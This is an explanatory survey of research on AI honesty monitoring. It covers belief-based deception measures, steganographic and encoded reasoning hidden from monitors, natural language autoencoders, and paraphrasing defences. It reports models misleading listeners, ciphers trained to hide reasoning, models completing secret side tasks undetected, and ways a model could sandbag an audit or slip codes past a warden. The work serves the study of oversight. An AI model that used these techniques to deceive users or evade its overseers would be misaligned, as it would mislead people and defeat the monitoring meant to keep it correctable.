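Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. For the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, they picked the goal-driven summary as the one that gave too favourable an impression of the facts in 56% of their judgements. For the 25 pairs with the smallest distortion, the figure was 14%. Order and wording can therefore mislead readers, though even in the most distorted pairs the effect was often too slight for the judges to object.

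### Measuring the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed scoring a conversation by its effect on the listener. One language model plays a speaker with private information, such as a house seller, and another plays the listener. The facts that matter form a list $\phi$, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. A further model estimates which statements the listener believes at the start, $b^0$, and after the speaker's last message, $b^n$. Belief misalignment is

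$$M = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the listener's errors over all the facts. If the buyer of the old house began by doubting the roof and believed in it after the assistant's two answers, the errors rose from 0 to 1 and the score is 1/2. A negative score means that the conversation left the listener better informed.

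Abdulhai and colleagues compared this measure with four others. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. The last column shows how closely each measure agreed with their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model considers deceptive | 0.672 |
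| Deception rating | Judge model's average rating of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a judge model says give false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |

The two measures that follow the listener's beliefs did best. With 60 conversations, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over deceptive regret may be chance. Either way, deceptive regret is flawed because it penalises a speaker for correcting a listener's mistakes. In one conversation, an honest seller told a buyer who had expected a garage and a basement that the house had neither. The conversation scored high on deceptive regret and −0.67 on belief misalignment.

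The advantage over counting falsehoods is more convincing, but the comparison was a little unfair. The instructions required the judge to decide whether a message gave "deliberately false" information, which meant guessing at motives as well as checking facts.

A falsehood count can miss false beliefs, as an example with a laptop shows. A customer hoping for a touchscreen asks a support agent about the screen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". When the customer asks directly whether that means a touchscreen, the agent talks about a streamlined interface. The customer ends up wrong about three of the laptop's five features, yet the judge counts no deceptive messages.

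The formula has weaknesses of its own. It adds up errors over all the facts, so a useful truth can cancel out a harmful falsehood. If the assistant also corrects the buyer's mistaken belief that the house has no garage, the buyer has one error before the conversation and one after it, and the score is zero. A rotten roof matters more than a garage, so a monitor should score important facts separately. The formula also divides by the number of messages, so an assistant could halve its score by spreading the same deception over twice as many messages.

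### What the models did, and what training changed

The study tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B, a Mistral model, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity fundraiser and a player in a bargaining game. When they weren't told to deceive, they scored an average of 0.41 on a scale that Abdulhai and colleagues had rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't mean that they lied 41% of the time.

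Training a model to follow instructions reduced misalignment in some tasks and increased it in others. The smaller Llama's misalignment score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, while the larger one's rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house-selling task. The increase may have occurred because a model that follows instructions well is better at persuasion.

Some of the results cast doubt on the measure. In a separate comparison of prompts for the house task, the larger instruction-trained Llama scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Four of the eight models scored lower when told to lie than by default. A good measure of deception should usually give models higher scores when they are told to lie, as this one did for most models in the bargaining game.

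Abdulhai and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama to sell houses without misleading buyers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model holds many practice conversations and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. They rewarded the model more when the listener's beliefs ended up closer to the truth. Misalignment fell to 0.11, from 0.42 for the original model and 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version.

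The model's score on the sales task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Some loss is natural, since a buyer who knows a house has no backyard has less reason to visit. But a simpler method, ordinary training on a filtered set of conversations, lowered misalignment to 0.25 and kept the sales score at 0.52.

### Net impressions and half-truths

US consumer law has for decades judged advertisements by their effect on the audience. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The agency considers the net impression of the whole advertisement, or as one court put it, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

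A Listerine label said that the mouthwash killed germs by the million on contact, and right after that it mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found that placing these statements together conveyed that Listerine could cure, prevent or relieve colds. Checking the claim about germs would not have exposed the misleading implication about colds.

The FTC's test also covers some omissions. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so failing to disclose that it isn't can be deceptive. But the agency sometimes requires evidence of what buyers assume. It dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that customers took them for the handmade work of Alaska Natives.

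Securities law is narrower. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids companies to make untrue statements of material fact to investors, or to omit material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether silence alone could break this part of the rule. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur, and an international regulation was due to limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5%. The company did not discuss the regulation in its offering documents. When it later announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell 41%, and an investor sued.

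The Court held unanimously that a pure omission doesn't violate the rule, but a half-truth can. A half-truth is a true statement that lacks an important qualification. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth. The Court sent the case back without explaining when an omission makes a statement misleading, as the National Law Review pointed out.

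The half-truth rule would be practical for a monitor. Every answer leaves out most of what could be said, so a monitor can't flag every omission. It can start with what the assistant said about the roof, then search the roofer's report for anything that would change the conclusion a buyer draws from that statement. The monitor needs access to the report, whereas a fact-checker can often check a stated claim against other sources.

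The table applies these tests to four versions of the conversation, as if both legal rules covered house sales.

| What happens | Fact check | Half-truth rule | FTC test | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant says the roof is sound, and a doubtful buyer believes it | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Assistant says the roof is sound, but the buyer doesn't believe it | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
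| Assistant mentions only the repair, and a doubtful buyer concludes that the roof is sound | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Assistant never mentions the roof, and the buyer assumed all along that it was sound | Pass | Pass | Depends on what buyers expect | Pass |

Belief misalignment doesn't flag the failed lie in the second row or the silence in the last row, because it measures only changes in belief and neither changed any. The FTC would still object to the lie, since it asks whether a practice is likely to mislead people and doesn't need proof that it did.

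A monitor should therefore count both false statements and false beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a lie that even improves a buyer's beliefs. A seller falsely says that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. If the buyer cares most about bedrooms, a monitor that looked only at beliefs might reward the lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids this problem by ignoring the listener and counting a knowing falsehood whenever a model asserts something it believes is false. That definition covers the failed lie but not the answer about the tiles, and it is often hard to establish what a model believes.

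### When the mistake is the listener's own

A person can misunderstand an honest answer, and blaming the assistant for that would be unfair. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may exaggerate deception when a listener reads too much into a minor cue. The FTC considers only reasonable interpretations. In its statement, it quotes a decision about people who think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A bakery elsewhere may use the name, because a few people's odd misunderstanding doesn't make it deceptive.

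An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and it presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. A monitor could apply the significant-minority test by showing an answer to several simulated readers and measuring what share of them form a false belief.

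Models can be poor stand-ins for reasonable readers, however. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news to suggest rumours that the fragments didn't establish. Twelve of 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. The posts didn't justify that conclusion, but the researchers had arranged them to encourage it, so the mistake wasn't entirely the model's. Hu and colleagues found that models judged such claims better after a monitor checked whether any post directly supported them. An honesty monitor could use a similar check to separate what an answer suggests from what a careless reader adds.

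### Simulated buyers and real ones

The instructions for the simulated listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' study give it no reason to suspect the speaker, but many home buyers distrust whatever the seller says. A monitor based on such a naive listener might flag sales talk that would fool hardly anyone.

The correlation of 0.788 is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the simulation predicts what people believe, because the 20 raters judged how deceptive a conversation looked. A better check would be to have people play the buyer and then test what they believe about the house. That experiment would resemble the consumer surveys that the FTC accepts as evidence of what an advertisement conveys.

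Training makes the mismatch more serious, because a model rewarded for informing a simulated buyer may learn tricks that work only on the simulation. A language model normally processes every word of a message, but as the FTC observes, many consumers glance at the headline and never read the fine print. The assistant could therefore learn to mention the rotting timbers in the last line of a long, cheerful message, which would give the simulated buyer the right belief but fail to inform many real buyers.

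Abdulhai and colleagues don't report that their trained model did anything like this, but their test couldn't have detected it, because they measured the improvement to 0.11 with the same kind of simulated listener that had supplied the reward. Testing the model on a different simulated listener would be an easy first check, and testing it on people would be better. Developers could also keep one simulated reader out of training and use it only in the monitor, so that the assistant can't learn how it interprets text.

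## Can a monitor detect content that only the intended recipient can decode?

Testing an answer on simulated readers works only if those readers can understand everything in it. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, so a simulated reader who doesn't know the code will find only the ordinary text.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard illustration comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners planning an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and stops any that looks suspicious, so they have to discuss the escape in letters that seem to be about something else.

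When an AI model writes the letters, the monitor is the warden. The recipient may be another model, or the same model reading its own reasoning trace at a later step. Encoded reasoning is a trace containing information that helps the model that wrote it but that a monitor can't read.

The classical way to judge such a scheme is to compare the coded letters with ordinary ones. If $P_0(x)$ is the probability of an ordinary letter $x$ and $P_1(x)$ its probability once the prisoners are using their code, the scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure when

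$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x) \log_2 \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} \le \varepsilon$$

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the code leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one prisoner normally mentions the weather in one letter out of ten. The two prisoners then agree that mentioning the weather means "tonight", and he starts mentioning it in half his letters. If the warden looks only for mentions of the weather, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂ 5 + 0.5 × log₂ (5/9), or about 0.74 bits. If the warden has to decide whether a single letter was written before or after the agreement, he can be right 70% of the time by suspecting the letters that mention the weather. But if the prisoner needs the signal only once in ten letters, the divergence is zero and the warden can only guess.

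This test requires a sample of letters known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody has such a sample for reasoning traces, because collecting one would require already knowing which traces contain hidden content. Traces also vary widely between models and training methods, so one model's traces are a poor standard for another's. Some researchers instead ask a language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden content that looks normal, and it can flag odd text that is a harmless side effect of training. For example, OpenAI's o3 model has produced traces with strange word choices, and it is unclear whether these are encoded reasoning or a quirk.

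Even a perfect sample wouldn't help a monitor detect a code that leaves the statistics unchanged, as in the one-letter-in-ten case. Researchers have built such codes for text from language models. A sender can also pick an existing text that happens to have the agreed meaning, so there is no alteration to find.

A monitor that models an ordinary reader therefore misses the hidden message, just as a literal one does. It can correctly judge that a stranger would learn nothing about an escape from a remark about rain, and it will pass the letter. The inference standard would give the right verdict only if the specified reader were the other prisoner, and the monitor doesn't have that prisoner's code.

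### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues test for hidden messages without needing the code, by measuring what the recipient can do with the text. Hidden messages serve a purpose, so they should help the recipient with something. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and has the recipient attempt it without the text and then with it. A comparison model of similar ability, but without the code, does the same. If the recipient improves much more than the comparison model, the text probably contains something that only the recipient can use.

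Each model's improvement is the usable information the text gives it, $I_{\text{rec}}$ for the recipient and $I_{\text{com}}$ for the comparison model. The steganographic gap is the difference between them, and the normalised gap divides that difference by the recipient's improvement:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{com}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{com}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

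For example, suppose the recipient and the comparison model both answer 50% of the questions correctly without the text. With the text, the recipient answers 90% correctly and the comparison model 60%. The recipient gains 40 points and the comparison model gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, so three quarters of the recipient's gain from the text was unavailable to the comparison model.

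The classical test is a special case where the task is to say whether a letter contains a code. The other prisoner always knows, so his accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, while the warden's accuracy in the weather example rises from 50% to 70%. The normalised gap is 30/50, or 0.6. If the code doesn't change the letter's statistics, the warden gains nothing and the gap is 1. A code that is perfectly hidden under the classical definition therefore produces the largest possible gap, provided the auditor can observe the recipient.

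An AI company can run this test on its own model because it can copy a reasoning trace, give it to any model, and examine the answers without letting anyone act on them. In most of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues told both models to answer immediately, so that neither could ignore the trace and solve the problem itself. They usually collected five traces per question and ten answers per trace, because the gap is an average over many cases. The gap is therefore better suited to auditing a model before release than to deciding whether to block a single reply.

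### What the gap showed in experiments

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly created the hidden content themselves. In the simplest experiment, the recipient read a plain trace while the comparison model read a copy with some words in ROT13. This time they spelled out the numbers as words so the cipher disguised them too. When both models were the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the gap was about 0 for plain traces and 1 for completely encoded ones. With half the words encoded, it was 0.20 on a puzzle about coin flips, 0.41 on school mathematics and 0.55 on harder multiple-choice questions. Encoding the same proportion of words can therefore hide very different shares of the useful content.

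Anwar and colleagues also used the coin puzzle, in which a model works out whether a coin ends on heads or tails after a series of flips, to test codes that a model had learned. They trained one small model to reason in ordinary words, one to use a single substitute for each side of the coin, and one to use two substitutes for each side. Reading its own trace raised the accuracy of the model with two substitutes by 52 percentage points. The same trace raised the accuracy of the model that used ordinary words by only about 4 points, giving a normalised gap of 0.92.

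When the model with the smaller code read that trace instead, it gained 37 points and the gap fell to 0.29. Two of the four substitutes were new to it. The model with no code also met two new substitutes when it read traces written in the smaller code, but the gap was 0.70. The number of unfamiliar words is therefore a poor predictor of how much a reader will miss. A reader who knows some of the substitutes can probably work out others from context.

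More thinking time also helped the comparison model. Anwar and colleagues made two untrained Qwen models reason for longer about a coded trace before answering. As reasoning time increased, the gap shrank and the models more often stated explicitly what the substitutes stood for. A monitor given too little time could therefore report a secret code in a message it could have read with more time. However, these codes were very simple, so the result is no reason to expect that extra time would break a strong one.

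In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about programs that misbehave on one secret input. Both readers had to find that input from the trace. The table shows how many percentage points the trace added to each reader's success rate, for different amounts of cipher training.

| Training examples | Recipient's gain | GPT-5's gain | Gap in points | Normalised gap, GPT-5 | Normalised gap, GPT-4.1 |
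|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 39.3 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 56.3 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 0 | 23.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gap grows as the model gets better at the cipher. The normalised gap for GPT-5 does grow, reaching its maximum in the last row, but the gap in points falls by more than half between the last two rows. In the last row, the recipient itself found less than a quarter of the secrets, and the result is probably based on only 17 traces, judging by the reported fractions. An auditor should look at both versions of the gap, since the normalised one can be large even when the recipient finds few of the secrets.

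GPT-5 also appears to be worse at reading the cipher than the older GPT-4.1, which seems unlikely. Anwar and colleagues examined GPT-5's replies and found that it often returned nothing when given the cipher, possibly because of its safety training. Part of the gap therefore comes from GPT-5 not answering. The untrained GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because it comes from the same model family as the recipient.

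### Loan summaries that any reader could decode

The gap should be zero when a text conveys something indirectly but openly. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a model that summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected each one from its own summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. A decision based on income and expenses alone would have been right only 70% of the time. They trained the model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without mentioning nationality.

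Given the summaries, the trained model and an untrained copy both predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1.00, which means the untrained model gained about twice as much from the summaries as the model that wrote them. Any capable reader could tell from the tone which applicants would get a loan. Neither model could tell an applicant's nationality from the summary, although nationality had determined the tone.

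A zero gap therefore doesn't mean that a text is harmless. These summaries conveyed a discriminatory decision without stating its basis, so a monitor that searched for mentions of nationality would have approved them. A monitor that assessed what an ordinary reader could infer about the decision would have caught the signal. An auditor needs both this kind of monitor and the steganographic gap, which helps detect what the monitor misses.

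The open signal may also be temporary. Anwar and colleagues based this experiment on an earlier one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model first used tone and then, after much more training, switched to a private code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model. Anwar and colleagues couldn't reproduce the switch because their training became unstable.

In a further experiment with loan summaries, models were taught six private codes based on formatting, word choice or the way a summary presented the facts. The recipients then predicted every decision correctly. Comparison models trained only on ordinary summaries were right 48% to 74% of the time, so the gap was 27 to 52 points across the six codes. This is encouraging, but the auditors knew that the codes existed and what they concealed.

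### How hidden content can escape the comparison

The auditor has to test the right task. If the prisoners' letters hide the time of an escape and the warden tests whether they help the recipient answer geography questions, the recipient will show no advantage. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a hidden message that helps with none of them but helps with some other task. They suggest testing a range of tasks based on specific threats. Adding a task never makes evasion easier. The method also misses hidden content that has no bearing on the tasks, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

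A message can also be useless until the recipient learns something else. Suppose the hidden word is either "same", which tells the other prisoner to escape tonight if the kitchen light is on and stay if it is off, or "opposite", which means the reverse. The writer can see the light and chooses the word that gives the right instruction. If the light is on half the time, a recipient in a windowless test room can decode the word and still not know whether to escape. The gap is zero there but becomes positive once he returns to his cell and sees the light. For an AI agent, the light could be the contents of a website or a sign that it is no longer being tested. Auditors therefore need to reproduce the conditions in which the model will work, which is difficult for an agent with internet access.

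Even in the right conditions, the effect may come too late. For example, a prisoner who learns the date of next month's escape may do nothing unusual this week. Anwar and colleagues consider this delay the main security weakness of their approach.

A recipient that knows about the test may underperform on purpose. In the worked example above, it could close the gap by answering 60% of the questions correctly with the text, instead of 90%. To do so, it would need to know how well the comparison model does. It also couldn't simply ignore the text, because a model that gains nothing from its own reasoning would look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend using several comparison models and keeping their identity secret. They haven't tested this against a model trying to evade detection.

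The opposite error occurs when the comparison model is too weak, because text that is merely difficult then looks as if it hides something. For one of the six codes for loan summaries, the comparison model was right only 48% of the time, which left a gap of 52 points. The main problem was that the summaries were long and cautious, while the comparison model had trained on short lists. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points, so about a third of the original gap had nothing to do with the code.

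A gap that persists with several strong comparison models is better evidence of a code, but it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. But if a company wants people to be able to follow its model's reasoning, it can use people as the comparison readers. A large gap would then be a problem whether or not the model intended it.

### Text written for a decoder

Two models that train together can also develop a private language without intending to hide anything, if nobody checks what their words mean to others. This is a concern with natural language autoencoders, which consist of two models. The verbaliser receives some of a language model's activations (its internal numbers) and describes them in a short English explanation. The decoder receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.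 Developers hope that a monitor can read the explanation to learn what was going on inside the language model.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study and first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The pair therefore starts out using plain English, but later training rewards only reconstruction.

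Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction can't guarantee that the explanation means to a monitor what it means to the decoder. Suppose the verbaliser writes "trademark" wherever it used to write "copyright", and the other way round, while the decoder swaps the words back before reading. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the decoder and $\sigma$ the swap, then

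$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a monitor that reads the explanation will now classify a conversation about trademarks as one about copyright. Something similar can happen in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained an autoencoder on implausible explanations. It later reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder, accounting for 68% of their variation instead of 70%, but a language model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

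To measure what a monitor can learn from the explanations, Denamganaï used real conversations with two models, 96 with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of it and then up to eight false versions of each account, with one or two details changed. A monitor had to pick out the true account using either the explanation or the transcript. Its score was

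$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

where $A$ is the share of false versions that it ranked below the true account, and $F$ is the same share when it received evidence from the wrong conversation. A gain of zero means that the evidence didn't help, and 100% means that it led to a perfect ranking. For example, a language model that read Qwen's explanations had $A = 0.615$ and $F = 0.563$, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or about 12%.

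Denamganaï also ran the test on decoders. A decoder can turn the explanation and each account into activations, and then select the account whose activations are most similar to the explanation's. Denamganaï tried the decoder trained with Qwen's verbaliser and one trained with Gemma's. Much like the steganographic gap, this compares two recipients of the same text, only one of which could have learned a private language. The table gives the results for Qwen, including a version of the test in which another wording replaced the true account.

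| Monitor | Evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | Explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own decoder | Explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's decoder | Explanation | 18.1% | 7.3% |

Gemma's decoder did at least as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own decoder did, so there is no sign that Qwen's pair had a private language that helped with this test. Gemma's pair may have shared some private meanings, since Gemma's decoder gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's from Gemma's explanations in their original wording. But when those explanations were reworded, Gemma's decoder did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï could not explain the reversal.

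Private meanings can't be the main reason that monitors learned so little, because Qwen's own decoder had trouble too. The language model did better with Gemma's explanations, but it still gained only about 25%. The explanations conveyed the general subject better. When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors that used Qwen's explanations or activations mostly gained between 58% and 74%. Training may cause this difference, since it never requires an explanation to rule out a close but false alternative.

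The near-perfect score for the transcript slightly overstates how well a monitor can do by reading it, because Denamganaï had already discarded false accounts that another model couldn't reject from the same transcript. A monitor also doesn't need an autoencoder for facts it can find in the transcript. Denamganaï therefore ran a second test about something the transcript doesn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had caused the answer. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to determine whether it had.

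The activations did contain this information. Given one case in which the hint had caused the answer and one in which it hadn't, a simple linear probe on Gemma's activations ranked the first higher 87% of the time on one set of questions and 76% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of Gemma's 630 explanations mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%. The decoders did no better than the other monitors, which suggests that the information was missing from the explanations rather than encoded in them. Denamganaï used explanations from only one point in each prompt, so explanations from other points might have mentioned the hint.

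Natural language autoencoders have done better at finding a secret that a model learned in training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a particular word. The autoencoder described how a model's activations differed from the original model's, rather than describing the activations directly, and this revealed the word for most of the models. Before a model had written anything, the method could also identify what it had been fine-tuned to do, while an output monitor would have had no text to judge.

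## Does paraphrasing a model's reasoning remove the need to judge it?

A reasoning trace is a message that a model writes to itself, since the model rereads everything it has written before adding each word. The company running the model can have a monitor judge the trace, but it can also change the wording before the model reads it back.

In the prison example, the warden could rewrite every letter in his own words and deliver the new version. If the prisoners had agreed that "Dear friend" means tonight and "Hello" means tomorrow, rewriting would probably remove the signal, even though the warden never knew about it. A paraphraser is a model that rewords text in the same way, keeping its meaning. If this works, a monitor no longer has to look for codes in the wording, but it still has to judge the meaning, because a paraphrased plan to cheat would still contain the plan.

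### Unfaithful, illegible and encoded reasoning

Paraphrasing helps with only some of the ways a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Suppose a model has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The answer is 5, by Pythagoras' theorem.

The trace is unfaithful if the reasons it gives did not produce the answer. For example, the model may have copied 5 from a hint in the question and written out the theorem as if it had used that instead. Anthropic tests for this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the model's output mentions using them. The trace is illegible if a person can't follow it, perhaps because it is garbled or in another language. It is encoded if it helps the model in ways that a monitor can't read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the example of a model that stores one bit by choosing between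 a bulleted and a numbered list, then uses that bit later in the trace.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately gave faults of this kind. One wrote plausible reasons for an answer it already had, another wrote about something unrelated, such as calendar arithmetic, and a third used a codebook. The researchers then replaced each trace with a paraphrase to see how this affected the model's answer. In principle, this test should expose the codebook but not the other two faults, because a made-up justification is just as useless after rewording.

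### What legibility scores measure

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text without help. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. The table shows some of the examples they gave the grader for the triangle question, all of which have the final answer 5.

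| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Complete reasoning, followed by a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

Emmons and colleagues graded reasoning only from correct answers to hard questions. A model can often answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, and its reasoning on a question it gets wrong may be muddled for reasons unrelated to monitoring. They checked the grader by damaging good traces. Using ciphers and invented languages reduced the legibility score to half the maximum or less, and deleting steps reduced the coverage score.

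Five models from 2025 scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. When a smaller model did the grading, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, while the other four models' scores moved by less than 1.5 points.

In the last row of the table, the trace ends with 2.92 but the model answers 5, so it is unclear how the model arrived at its answer. The trace still gets full marks, because a monitor could read all the reasoning that the answer requires. A trace that encodes information in its formatting could get full marks too. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how models reason by default, and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor. They also advise against rewarding models for high scores in training, since a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

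A readable trace can also leave out the most important information, and a paraphraser can't restore it. Anthropic told models to secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job, with another model as the monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, more than earlier models.

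### How much a paraphraser removes

The idea of paraphrasing as a defence comes from Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They first showed that a model could hide its reasoning by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to record an intermediate result in its choice of opening sentence. This helped the model work out users' political views and tell them what they wanted to hear.

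To test the defence, they hid a random string of bits in each answer, had a model paraphrase the answer, and then tried to recover the string. They estimated how much information got through with the formula

$$C = n + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2\frac{1-f}{2^n-1}$$

where $n$ is the length of the string in bits and $f$ is the share of answers from which they recovered it perfectly. For example, if a 30-bit string survives in 10% of answers, $C$ is about 2.5 bits per answer.

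After paraphrasing under the right conditions, none of the codes tested carried more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average. A kilobyte is about a thousand characters, and 3 bits can pick one of eight possibilities. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte trace could hold 60 bits, or about twelve random letters. That could be enough to leak a password, but it leaves little room for a long chain of hidden reasoning, especially if the paraphraser rewrites each part before the model continues.

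The estimate is cautious in one respect, because Roger and Greenblatt expected their codes to be at least as good as any a model would learn by itself. They built the codes with programs that could call language models any number of times. However, the paraphraser must be too weak to recognise and preserve a code, yet good enough to keep the answer useful. They mostly used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output. Some texts are also hard to paraphrase. A paraphraser may leave an unfamiliar acronym unchanged because it cannot determine whether the acronym is real. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising answers that look suspiciously hard to paraphrase, so somebody still has to judge the text.

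Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that codes carried by a text's meaning survive paraphrasing better than codes carried by its wording.

A company could leave a paraphraser on permanently, so that the model always continued from reworded text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests first checking whether the model performs and behaves the same with the paraphraser as without it. If it does, the model probably doesn't depend on reasoning that others can't read, though even strong paraphrasing can't rule out hidden reasoning.

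A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the model may just be unused to seeing its words changed. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, reports that dividing the reasoning into chunks alone reduced performance. Training a model to work with paraphrased text might solve this, but it could also teach the model a code that survives paraphrasing.

### Training one model on the originals and another on paraphrases

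Roger used a different test that avoids interrupting the model. It uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. The tester has a second model paraphrase a finished model's traces, then trains two copies of the base model (the finished model before it learned to reason), one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. If the original wording carried hidden information that helped the finished model, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

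Roger tried this with 10,000 maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the two copies were about equally accurate. Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6 with 11,000 maths transcripts and a newer paraphraser, and the two copies again performed very similarly on a set of competition problems. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its maths traces. However, it tested a version from late in training rather than the final one. It also tested only maths, and other kinds of work might give a model more reason to hide a plan.

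The traces may contain a code even when there is no gap in performance between the two copies. Anwar and colleagues point out that the code may survive the paraphraser, or that the base model may fail to learn it even from the original traces. A paraphraser can also replace one pattern with another. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the copy trained on paraphrases could learn the reversed code. Roger hopes that a paraphraser either standardises such choices or makes them at random.

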